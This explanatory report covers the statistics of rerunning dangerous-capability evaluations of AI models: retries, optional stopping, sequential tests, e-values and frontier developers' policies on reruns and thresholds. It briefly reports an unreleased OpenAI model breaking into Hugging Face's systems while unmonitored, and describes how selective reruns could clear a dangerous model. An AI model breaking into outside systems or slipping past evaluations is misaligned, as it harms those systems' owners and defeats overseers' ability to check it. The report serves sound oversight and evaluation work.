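Real variants may differ in what they can do, so choosing the one with the fewest successes could also pick out a model that really is safer. The scores used to choose it can't show how much of the difference was luck. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) suggests confirming the choice with independent data. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer would pick a variant first, then run one new evaluation whose result counts. With one success allowed, a dangerous variant would then have the usual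 3.4% chance of passing, however many variants the developer started with.

### When attempts are correlated

Attempts are correlated if an alarm on one makes an alarm on the next more likely. This often happens when a developer reruns the same prompts with the same grader. In the extreme case, every attempt gives the same result, so the rates of false passes and false alarms are the same as for a single attempt.

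A simple example lies between that extreme and full independence. Suppose one in ten sets of prompts is so poor that the dangerous model succeeds on only 2% of trials. With no successes allowed, the model's chance of passing a single attempt is 4.1%. If the developer draws new prompts for each of seven attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 25%. If the developer keeps the same prompts, the chance is 13%, because nine in ten sets are good and retrying with a good set rarely produces a pass.

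Correlation between attempts also limits how many false alarms retries can correct. If one grader in ten is so lenient that a safe model appears to succeed on 10% of trials, the false-alarm rate after seven attempts is 6% with a new grader each time and 13% with the same grader throughout.

When attempts resemble one another, 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ overstates the harm from retries, and βᵏ overstates the benefit. Similarly, McCloskey and Michaillat prove that their cutoff still keeps false positives below the target if earlier failures make the next success no more likely than on a first attempt. They show that this condition usually holds when scientists pool data from several experiments or try similar analyses of one dataset.

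Repeated runs of an AI evaluation can give similar results. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of 155 safety tests for AI agents, includes a check in which the same 60 cases were run three times. The number of successful attacks was the same every time in 16 of 30 categories, and varied by no more than one in 27. The second figure is weak evidence of stability, because there were only two cases per category on average. But if every case had been a coin toss, only about five categories would have had the same number every time. The results for each case were probably quite stable, so a developer who reran them would have gained less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

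Individual answers can change between runs even when the total stays stable. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to identical prompts, and its estimates kept shifting as the samples accumulated. Broadwater and Broadwater also found that some prompts that look safe after a single answer fail later. Rerunning identical prompts therefore still gives a dangerous model some new chances to pass.

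Yang and Chen express correlation as an equivalent number of independent tries. For the correlations they consider, 27 related variants need the same adjustment as between 5 and 19 independent ones. If that range applied to the running example, the chance of a false pass with one success allowed would be between 16% and 48%, instead of 60%. These figures are only an illustration, because Yang and Chen derived the range for leaderboard scores.

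The correlation between attempts is also easy to measure wrongly. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on about 14,000 general-knowledge questions and 1,300 mathematics problems. Across individual questions, the typical correlation between two variants was about 0.9. But the variants were ranked by the plain average of their two test scores, and the smaller mathematics test contributed 91% of the random variation in that average. The correlation between the average scores was only 0.46. This correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the knowledge test, rather than single questions, as the randomly sampled units. A developer who argues that two attempts were nearly the same would therefore have to show that their final results were correlated, not just most of their answers.

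The average correlation between variants can also mislead. If a developer tests twenty near-copies and one variant that differs from them, the average will be high, but the different variant still gives the developer an extra chance of a lucky result. Yang and Chen therefore use the lowest correlation between any two variants, which outsiders can't measure when the variants are private.

Their guarantee also requires the developer to fix the set of variants before seeing any test results, and the proof by McCloskey and Michaillat has a similar weakness. A developer who studies each alarm and adjusts the prompts, the grading or the model to avoid the next one becomes more likely to pass after each failure. The formula for independent retries overstates false passes when the developer simply repeats the test, but it can understate them when the developer makes these adjustments.

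## Does it matter if the developer adds trials instead of starting again?

It matters a great deal, because adding trials, unlike a retry, doesn't erase the earlier successes. With optional stopping, the developer keeps all the data, adds more trials, and stops once the total amounts to a pass. Patra and Jha similarly distinguish monitoring (when people look at their data) from selection (what they report).

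Suppose the dangerous model in the running example fails its first check by succeeding at least twice in 50 trials. Starting again gives it another 3.4% chance of passing, which brings its total chance to 6.6%. A developer who adds 50 trials instead has to judge all 100 together, and a 5% test on 100 trials allows four successes. The model's total chance of passing across the two checks is then 4.8%. The second check adds less than a restart would because the first 50 trials still count, so a model that succeeded at least five times in them can't pass.

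### Repeated looks at a 5% test

Optional stopping still weakens an ordinary test. If a developer checks after every trial and stops as soon as a 5% test would pass the model, the dangerous model can pass with no successes in the first 29 trials, one in the first 46, two in the first 61, three in the first 76 or four in the first 89. Each of these results alone has a probability below 5%, but the chance of getting at least one of the five is 11.5%.

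The statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how fast this error grows. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints some of their figures, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives matching ones for up to 1,000 looks. The table shows the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level when two treatments are equally good. The last column gives the chance for the same number of independent restarts.

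| Looks or attempts | Growing data, measured outcomes | Growing data, either-or outcomes | Fresh restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | | nearly 100% |

Checking results repeatedly inflates the error rate less when outcomes are either-or, partly because the first few results can't reach significance whatever they are. This applies to AI trials that succeed or fail, although the exact figures depend on the success rate and when the results are checked.

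The extra checks also help safe models pass. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that collecting more data after a disappointing result raises a study's power as well as its false-positive rate. In the running example, a single check after all 89 trials gives a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, and checking after every trial lowers it to 2.4%.

Doctors once routinely looked at a clinical trial's results partway through and then decided whether to continue. Of 40 cancer trials that Pocock surveyed, 33 had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 whose organisers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no rule for when to stop.

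### Why the cutoff eventually gives way

If the developer keeps adding trials and rechecking the results, an ordinary 5% test is certain to eventually pass a model whose true success rate is exactly at the 10% limit, as the dangerous model's is. When the number of trials is large, the test passes a model if its number of successes is at least about 1.64 standard deviations below the number expected at 10%. Once the developer has run a hundred times as many trials, the original data make up only 1% of the total, so the model has an almost independent 5% chance of passing, and a developer who never stops gets infinitely many such chances.

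But each new chance takes about a hundred times as many trials as the last, whereas a restart takes only 50. This is why the error from repeated looks grows slowly in the table.

If a model is well above the limit, adding trials makes it less likely to pass at each later check. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a 1 in 5,200 chance of passing the 50-trial evaluation with one success allowed. If the developer adds 50 trials and allows four successes in total, the model's chance of passing the second check is about 1 in 270,000. The expected number of successes grows in proportion to the number of trials, while random variation grows only with its square root, so a pass by luck becomes less and less likely. Adding 50 trials at a time forever would raise the model's total chance of passing by less than 0.001 percentage points. With unlimited restarts, it would pass after about 5,200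 attempts on average.

### Planning the looks in advance

A developer can keep the overall error rate within the 5% limit by planning the number of looks at the data in advance and using a stricter level at each one. Pocock calculated this level as 2.94% for two looks, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests would require 0.5%, but the planned looks need a milder correction because they share most of their data.

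McPherson had already published a similar table for doctors in 1974. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) credit it with making the problem understandable to people without statistical training. But regulators didn't endorse such methods until 1998.

Pocock illustrates the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed five times. By the fifth analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis but was above the method's threshold of 0.0158. Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

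A developer can divide the allowance unequally between looks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares Pocock's method with O'Brien and Fleming's, which requires much stronger evidence at early looks than at later ones. Similarly, a developer could pass a model after 50 trials if it has no successes, and otherwise continue to 100 trials and allow up to four successes in total. The false-pass rate is then 2.7% and the false-alarm rate 5.0%, almost the same as for a fixed evaluation of 100 trials. More than a third of safe models pass after only 50 trials.

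A developer who didn't plan to add trials can still do so under a principle from drug trials, which Brannath and Fischer (2026) describe in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*. Suppose the plan was 89 trials with up to four successes, and the model has succeeded three times in the first 50. To pass, it can succeed at most once in the remaining 39, which a dangerous model would do 8.8% of the time. The developer may replace those 39 trials with any other test that passes a dangerous model no more than 8.8% of the time, such as 67 trials with up to three successes. The original 5% limit on passing a dangerous model still holds, and a safe model's chance of passing from that point rises from 82% to 95%. The developer has to fix the new plan before running any more trials.

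### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. Wald developed it during the Second World War, and Ludbrook notes that it stayed classified until after the war because it was such an economical way to test munitions.

The evaluator keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are from the safe model to how likely they are from the dangerous one. It starts at 1. Each failure by the model multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If α is the target false-pass rate and β the target false-alarm rate, the test ends as follows:

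- The model passes when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α.
- The test raises an alarm when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α).

With both targets at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Any sequence of results that ends in a pass is at least 19 times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one. A model's chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences, so the dangerous model's chance is at most 1/19 of the safe model's, and therefore at most about 5%.

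By Wald's standard approximation, the test takes an average of about 52 trials for the safe model and 31 for the dangerous one. The smallest fixed evaluation that meets the same targets takes 89, so the test needs about 42% fewer trials for the safe model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who apply Wald's test to dangerous capabilities, report average reductions of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The reduction matters most for expensive evaluations, such as laboratory studies with novices, though those also take longest to produce each result.

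The test has no maximum length, but when trials are independent, the ratio will eventually cross one of the limits. For such trials, *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates the danger when it warns that the test may never reach a decision if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. In the running example, even a model with a 5% success rate, close to the hardest case, would take fewer than 100 trials on average. A more serious problem is that this model's result would be close to a coin toss, because Wald's test controls errors only for the two rates it compares and more extreme ones.

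### E-values and Ville's inequality

Wald's test requires the developer to stop at an alarm. A developer who expects to be tempted to continue can drop the lower limit and treat the ratio as an e-value. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the starting assumption is true. The ratio qualifies because, for a model with a 10% success rate, the average multiplier per trial is

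0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1

A higher success rate makes the average smaller, so the starting assumption can cover every rate of 10% or more.

Ville's inequality limits how often such a running measure can ever become large. If *E* starts at 1 and its average never rises, then

P(*E* ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose 1,000 dangerous models each start with an e-value of 1, and testing of a model stops if its e-value reaches 20. The e-values add up to 1,000 at the start, and their total is not expected to grow. If more than 50 models were expected to reach 20, their e-values alone would bring the expected total above 1,000. So no more than 5% of the models can be expected to reach 20, however often the developer checks the results and whatever its reason for stopping or continuing.

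A run with no successes needs 36 trials to reach 20, because 1.089³⁶ is just over 21. Each success adds about 20 trials.

| Successes | Trials needed to reach 20 (5% false passes) | Trials needed to reach 200 (0.5% false passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 63 |
| 1 | 56 | 83 |
| 2 | 75 | 103 |
| 3 | 95 | 122 |

A tenfold stricter cutoff therefore keeps its full guarantee under any stopping rule and requires less than twice as many trials. The safe model needs about 59 trials on average to reach a cutoff of 20 and about 104 to reach a cutoff of 200.

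The e-value test lets the developer stop at any time, but it makes more errors than a planned evaluation. If the developer gives up after 95 trials, the e-value test has 4.3% false passes and 9.1% false alarms, compared with 3.3% and 4.2% for a planned evaluation of 95 trials that allows four successes. However, the e-value test needs only about 55 trials on average for a safe model.

In Patra and Jha's simulation of a study with 100 looks at the data, an unadjusted 5% test produced false positives 37.6% of the time and their e-value procedure 2.2%. The second rate is well below the permitted 5%, which shows that an e-value can be more cautious than necessary. Brannath and Fischer explain that drug-trial designs usually aim to use the whole error allowance, while e-values often leave some unused in exchange for flexibility. For example, an evaluation that ends with one success in 50 trials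 has an e-value of 13, which is too low to pass, but the developer can run six more trials months later and pass the model if none of them succeeds.

Ville's inequality can't correct for a badly designed evaluation. The average multiplier has to stay at or below 1 after every possible history, so the dangerous model must always have at least a 10% chance of succeeding on the next trial. If the developer makes ten attempts at a single task and the first nine fail, that task may be too hard for the model, and its chance on the tenth could be well below 10%. Multiplying by 1.089 again would then overstate the evidence of safety. Poor prompts cause the same error from the first trial by lowering the model's chance of success.

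### What a restart does to the guarantee

Suppose a model succeeds twice in its first ten trials. Its e-value is then about 0.08, and it needs 65 more trials without a success to reach 20. If the developer discards those ten trials and starts again, the e-value returns to 1 and the model needs only 36 trials without a success. Restarting makes the evidence of safety look nearly 13 times stronger before any new trials have been run.

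If a developer makes *k* attempts and reports only the one that reaches 1/α, the limit on the chance of a false pass rises to *k*α, because each attempt can add up to α. Seven attempts raise the limit from 5% to 35% at a cutoff of 20, and from 0.5% to 3.5% at a cutoff of 200. The stricter cutoff keeps the limit lower, but the guarantee now depends on how many attempts the developer makes.

A developer can restart and keep the 5% limit by carrying the old e-value forward, which is the same as adding trials. Another way is to plan for the restarts in advance. A developer who wants up to seven attempts could divide the starting e-value of 1 into seven equal stakes, start each attempt with one of them, and pass the model only when the total reaches 20. A clean attempt then needs 59 trials instead of 36, because its stake has to grow about 140-fold. The 5% limit still holds, even though a bad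 attempt hardly affects the next one.

### Sequential tests for AI systems

Several teams adapted these methods to AI evaluations in 2026. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who chooses each test case after seeing the earlier results. The auditor looks for a weak spot, meaning a group of inputs on which the system performs below a required standard. The audit tracks two e-values at once. The first measures evidence against the assumption that no weak spot exists, and the second measures evidence against the assumption that this auditor's strategy will find one. The system fails if the first e-value reaches 20 and passes if the second does.

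The auditor has to set a search budget in advance. A test can raise an alarm at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can give a useful pass before that budget runs out. Until then, a test that keeps false passes below 5% can't pass sound systems more than 5% of the time either, because an auditor who is still learning might be about to find the weak spot.

One experiment simulated an AI system that had become worse at chemistry, with 100 audits for each degree of damage. An auditor who knew where the weakness was typically needed only 15 to 25 test cases to prove it. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed the weakness and passed the system. Those passes were mathematically correct because a pass meant only that the particular audit had found nothing.

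Another experiment used an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An auditing method that used earlier results to choose the next cases tested the weak categories more often, and it needed fewer cases than any method except one that was given the weak categories beforehand. These audits measured ordinary accuracy, but the same approach could be used to find a few prompts on which a model is dangerous.

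Developers may also keep testing because the next session could reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, present a method that calculates an upper limit on that probability after every session. The developer can stop once the limit is low enough, and the method keeps the chance of stopping too early below a chosen level.

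The quantity they measure falls as testing goes on, because each new kind of failure becomes a known one. Early sessions reveal many new kinds of failure, so an e-value that counted every session would lose nearly all its stake at the start. The method therefore divides its initial stake among e-values that start at different sessions, much like the seven stakes above. Zhou and colleagues use the same approach.

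Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A version that used a cheap, imperfect judge for most sessions needed only 896 trusted labels, but 8,943 sessions. The guarantee holds if the sampled tasks are like those users will bring, or differ from them in a known way. It would be weaker evidence about misuse, because attackers deliberately look for unusual tasks.

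*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that divide a dangerous task into steps and test each one separately. Suppose a task has four steps and the model fails all ten trials at each. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, then under the paper's assumptions the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. The user's ability to retry therefore matters as well as the developer's. The result also requires the evaluator to fix the number of trials beforehand, so a developer who changes it after seeing results has to recalculate the error rate.

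### Do Bayesian measures depend on when testing stops?

A Bayesian evaluator starts with the odds that a model is dangerous and updates them with the likelihood ratio. The updated odds depend on the starting odds and the data, not on why the developer stopped. If the starting odds are right and the evaluator counts all the data, the updated odds remain accurate even when the developer decides when to stop by looking at the results so far.

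How often a dangerous model passes can still depend on when the developer stops. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and the developer releases a model once the odds of danger fall to 1 to 100. The likelihood ratio in favor of safety then has to reach about 11. With unlimited trials, every safe model eventually reaches that ratio, and so do up to 9% of dangerous ones. Of 1,000 models, 900 safe ones and at most 9 dangerous ones pass, so no more than 1% of the models that pass are dangerous, consistent with the 1 to 100 odds. But if half of the models are actually dangerous and the developer still assumes one in ten, 8% of the models that pass could be dangerous.

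A likelihood ratio between two fixed success rates is an e-value, so it has Ville's guarantee whatever the starting odds. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out that if the evaluator instead starts with a range of possible rates and averages over them, the limit on false passes holds on average across dangerous models but not necessarily for each one.

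An evaluator might assume that half of dangerous models succeed 10% of the time and the other half 50%. A few failures in a row practically rule out 50%, so the evidence of safety soon becomes twice what it would be against 10% alone. With a cutoff of 20 and no limit on trials, a model with a 50% success rate almost never passes, but one with a 10% success rate passes nearly 10% of the time, even though the average is below 5%. A developer worried about dangerous models with the lower success rate should therefore compare the safe rate with 10% alone.

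Other Bayesian rules stop testing when an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents such a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. By default, the tool stops when the range that should contain the true score with 97% probability is narrower than 5 percentage points, or when further trials have almost stopped narrowing it. Pilditch tested the tool on three kinds of scoring at three levels of performance, with about 2,000 planned trials in each of the nine cases. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average.

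These results support using the tool to measure performance, but they don't establish a limit on false passes. In a separate simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80%. The method assumes that test items are interchangeable within each group and arrive in random order.

Success rates in dangerous-capability evaluations are often very low, so a run of failures can make an estimate look precise before a rare success appears. Pilditch's tool therefore treats the range as five times wider when the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine main tests triggered this safeguard because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately. A developer could still use the tool to decide how long to test and an e-value to decide whether the model passes, because Ville's inequality holds whatever the reason for stopping.

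## Do AI developers rerun evaluations, and what do they report?

Developers rerun evaluations, for example to test a new version of a model or to follow up a worrying result. The published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI don't limit how often the company may run an evaluation or require it to report every run. Outsiders can read about some follow-ups, but without a full record they can't tell how often a published pass came after a worrying result that the developer didn't publish.

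### What the companies' policies require

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the framework's previously hypothetical Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under the framework, OpenAI runs automated evaluations before it releases any new frontier model. It does the same for agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and for big changes to an existing model's release, such as letting customers retrain it. It can also evaluate a checkpoint (a saved version of an unfinished model) during training. The framework doesn't apply if an existing report on safeguards already covers the risks.

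The Safety Advisory Group judges the results, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each area of risk and the reasons for its decision, although it may summarise or withhold some of this. A full account of the scope might include the number of runs, but the framework doesn't require it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the revision, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

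OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document about the company's legal duties, does mention repeat testing. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or suspects that the model's risks have changed. Every six months, it decides whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. These rules address changes in the model or its risks, not a second attempt at the same test on the same model.

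Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on December 2. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

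Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The report must include the evaluations of each model, their results and, "as appropriate", other evidence the company considered. The policy has no explicit rule about reporting an alarm that a later run contradicted, though a conscientious author might include it.

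Anthropic also promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version and to show the full version to at least 200 employees. Both measures protect against cuts made after the report is complete, but not against the experts leaving a run out of the report in the first place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

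Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. The company relies mainly on early-warning evaluations, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches one of those levels. In the first version of the framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The warnings had to come early enough that a model would not reach one of the levels before the next round of tests.

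Such a buffer works like a stricter cutoff. In the running example, a developer could require an evaluation to rule out a 5% success rate instead of 10%. That takes 59 trials without a success, and a safe model with a 2% success rate would set off an alarm 70% of the time. The developer therefore needs a way to handle premature alarms.

Google DeepMind uses the early warnings in a broader assessment, which it describes as a systematic search for risks, a full analysis of what the model can do, and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 update, describes the framework as improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

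### Why did Anthropic stop relying on fixed tests?

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to applying stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities. In October 2024 the company stopped requiring evaluations to be specified in advance. According to the changelog in its current policy, fixed tests could miss new risks or raise alarms long before a model was dangerous, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Instead, the company had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever tests it thought best.

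Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, explaining that capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models did well on most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high, either. A large laboratory trial that the company supported still gave ambiguous results, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

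Two or three successes in 50 trials are also ambiguous in the running example, because they prove neither safety nor danger at the 5% level. A dangerous model gets one of these results 22% of the time and a safe one 25% of the time. More trials would solve that problem, but they wouldn't have resolved Anthropic's doubt, which was mostly about what success on a quick test implies for making a real weapon.

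In these unclear cases the company applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It found it hard to make a public case for other companies or governments to act, because it was uncertain itself.

Besides ambiguity, Anthropic blamed the rewrite on a political climate hostile to regulation, and feared that one company couldn't meet the requirements at the highest capability levels alone. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still contains capability thresholds, but for future models it calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control instead of the specific lists of safeguards in earlier versions. GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

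Without a fixed cutoff, retries could be either less or more of a problem. One lucky run doesn't automatically clear a model, and people who see all the runs can weigh them together, which is much better than counting only the last one. But they can also find reasons to discount an alarm. Nobody can calculate how often an unspecified judgement would clear a dangerous model, because a formula such as 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ requires α, the probability of clearing the model on a single run.

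### What happens when the threshold moves?

A developer can also get a pass by loosening the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose its stated cutoff is no successes in 50 trials, but it would accept one success if that happened. Its real cutoff is then one success, and the false-pass rate is 3.4% instead of the stated 0.5%. As with retries, the higher rate applies even if the developer never has to loosen the threshold.

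Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed several times. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company added that ruling out this ability was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold two weeks later.

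The present threshold is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised the wording in April to clarify that it meant the speed of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It said it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

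A model that could do only entry-level research would therefore no longer cross this threshold. Crossing the old threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to explain how it was addressing the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. The company had already promised to write such an explanation for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and its Risk Reports now cover that risk too. Anthropic thus dropped the old cutoff but kept its main consequence, so it would gain little from keeping a model below that cutoff.

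Two older examples come from Anthropic in October 2024. The company turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help) into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more evaluations instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the capability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't need them. Anthropic also reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy for testing autonomy with tasks it considered a stronger measure of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

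Anthropic's published account of these changes doesn't report that a model had reached an old threshold before the company replaced it. Outsiders can at least see the changes, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on the new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. They would have no such record of a retry that a developer didn't publish.

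### Following up only the alarms

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can order a deep dive after any result, and the company also plans periodic deep dives to check that its automated evaluations are working. But the group can clear a model that stays below the indicative thresholds without ordering a deep dive. If most deep dives follow results that cross a threshold, OpenAI usually doesn't recheck passing results.

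This second look differs from a retry because the deep dive should be a better test. Suppose the developer runs the 50-trial evaluation, allows one success, gives any model that exceeds that limit a deep dive, and treats the deep dive's result as final. If the deep dive wrongly clears 1% of dangerous models, the overall false-pass rate rises from 3.4% to 4.3%. Repeating the 50 trials instead would raise it to 6.6%. A less reliable deep dive that clears 10% of dangerous models would raise it to 13%, which is worse than a plain retry. Giving every model the better deep dive, including those that passed the first test, would lower the rate to 1% but would be expensive.

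Developers have to follow up some results because, as the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes, some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but doing well on them doesn't establish that the model has it. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through making one, but if it can answer them, it needs a harder test. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This policy makes it much less risky to retest only the worrying results, because an unclear second result doesn't clear the model.

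In the Astra case, OpenAI announced its alarm within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out a Critical capability, without waiting for the later evaluations that confirmed it. If those evaluations had cleared the model, the public would have known that a pass had followed an alarm and could have asked what changed. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI has had alarms it never announced, or what it does with them.

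Developers can also ask experts for their opinions again. Suppose a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model meets a threshold, and five say yes. Suppose also that the question is hard enough that one in five people would change their answer if asked again. If the company goes back only to the five who said yes, perhaps because it suspects they misunderstood the question, it should expect one to switch, leaving four yes answers. If it goes back to all 20, it should expect one of the five to switch to no and three of the other 15 to switch to yes, for a total of seven. The company may be sincere in following up, and some of the five may really have misunderstood. But the people who said no could have misunderstood too, and if the company never asks them again, the number of yes answers can only stay the same or fall.

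OpenAI's framework rejects one kind of rerun. The company used to judge safeguards partly by repeating the capability evaluations on the protected model, but it now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every harmful request would record no successes in 50 trials, but it would still have the capability, and anyone who got around the refusals could use it. The result would show only that the safeguards withstood those 50 requests. OpenAI now tests capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it assesses the safeguards separately.

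### When repetition raises more alarms

Developers also repeat evaluations to check whether a model can do more than earlier tests found. OpenAI, for example, reassesses its evaluations when there are better techniques for drawing out a capability. Underestimating a model can have serious consequences. Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated what an unreleased model could do, and so was not monitoring it when it broke into Hugging Face's systems.

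Suppose a developer has three sets of prompts, only one of which elicits the dangerous model's full 10% success rate. With the other two, the model succeeds 2% of the time, like the safe one. If the developer picks one set at random and allows at most one success in 50 trials, the dangerous model will pass 50% of the time. If a model must pass with all three sets, the dangerous model will pass only 1.8% of the time, but the safe model will fail 60% of the time instead of 26%.

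Here the developer keeps the result least favourable to release, whereas after a retry it keeps the most favourable one. An outsider therefore learns very little from the number of runs alone. A developer that ran an evaluation three times could have been unusually thorough or could have been rerunning it to get a pass. To tell which, the outsider needs to know which run decided the outcome.

The number of attempts per task has a similar effect. In best-of-*N*, a common technique, a model tries a task several times and evaluators count its best attempt. In its October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as best-of-*N* and prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps.

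With ten independent attempts at each task, the dangerous model in the example would complete 65% of the tasks instead of 10%, and the safe one 18% instead of 2%. A cutoff of one success in 50 tasks would then flag practically every safe model. Raising the cutoff to 20 tasks would bring both error rates below 0.1%, but the evaluation would take 500 attempts instead of 50. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many attempts the model had at each task.

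Whether developers have an incentive to avoid an alarm probably depends on what the alarm would lead to. OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before a formal verdict, and it expects to reuse existing safeguards for most later releases. If a model's predecessor already had the strictest safeguards for biology, another biology alarm changes almost nothing. The temptation to retry should be strongest the first time a model approaches a new threshold, when an alarm could delay a release or halt development.

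### Which snapshot counts?

A company that tests several snapshots of a model during training has to decide which result to use. Suppose it tests four equally capable snapshots, with 50 trials each. The limit is one success per snapshot in the first three rows of the table, and nine successes across all 200 trials in the last row.

| Result that decides | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
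| Snapshot with the fewest successes | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Final snapshot | 3.4% | 26% |
| Snapshot with the most successes | under 0.1% | 71% |
| Total for all four | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Using the snapshot with the fewest successes is equivalent to allowing four attempts. The total looks best only because the snapshots are equally capable, and models usually improve during training. If the first three snapshots succeed 2% of the time and only the last has reached 10%, the dangerous final model passes 72% of the time under the total, because the low early results dilute the last one. An average score could conceal a new capability in the same way.

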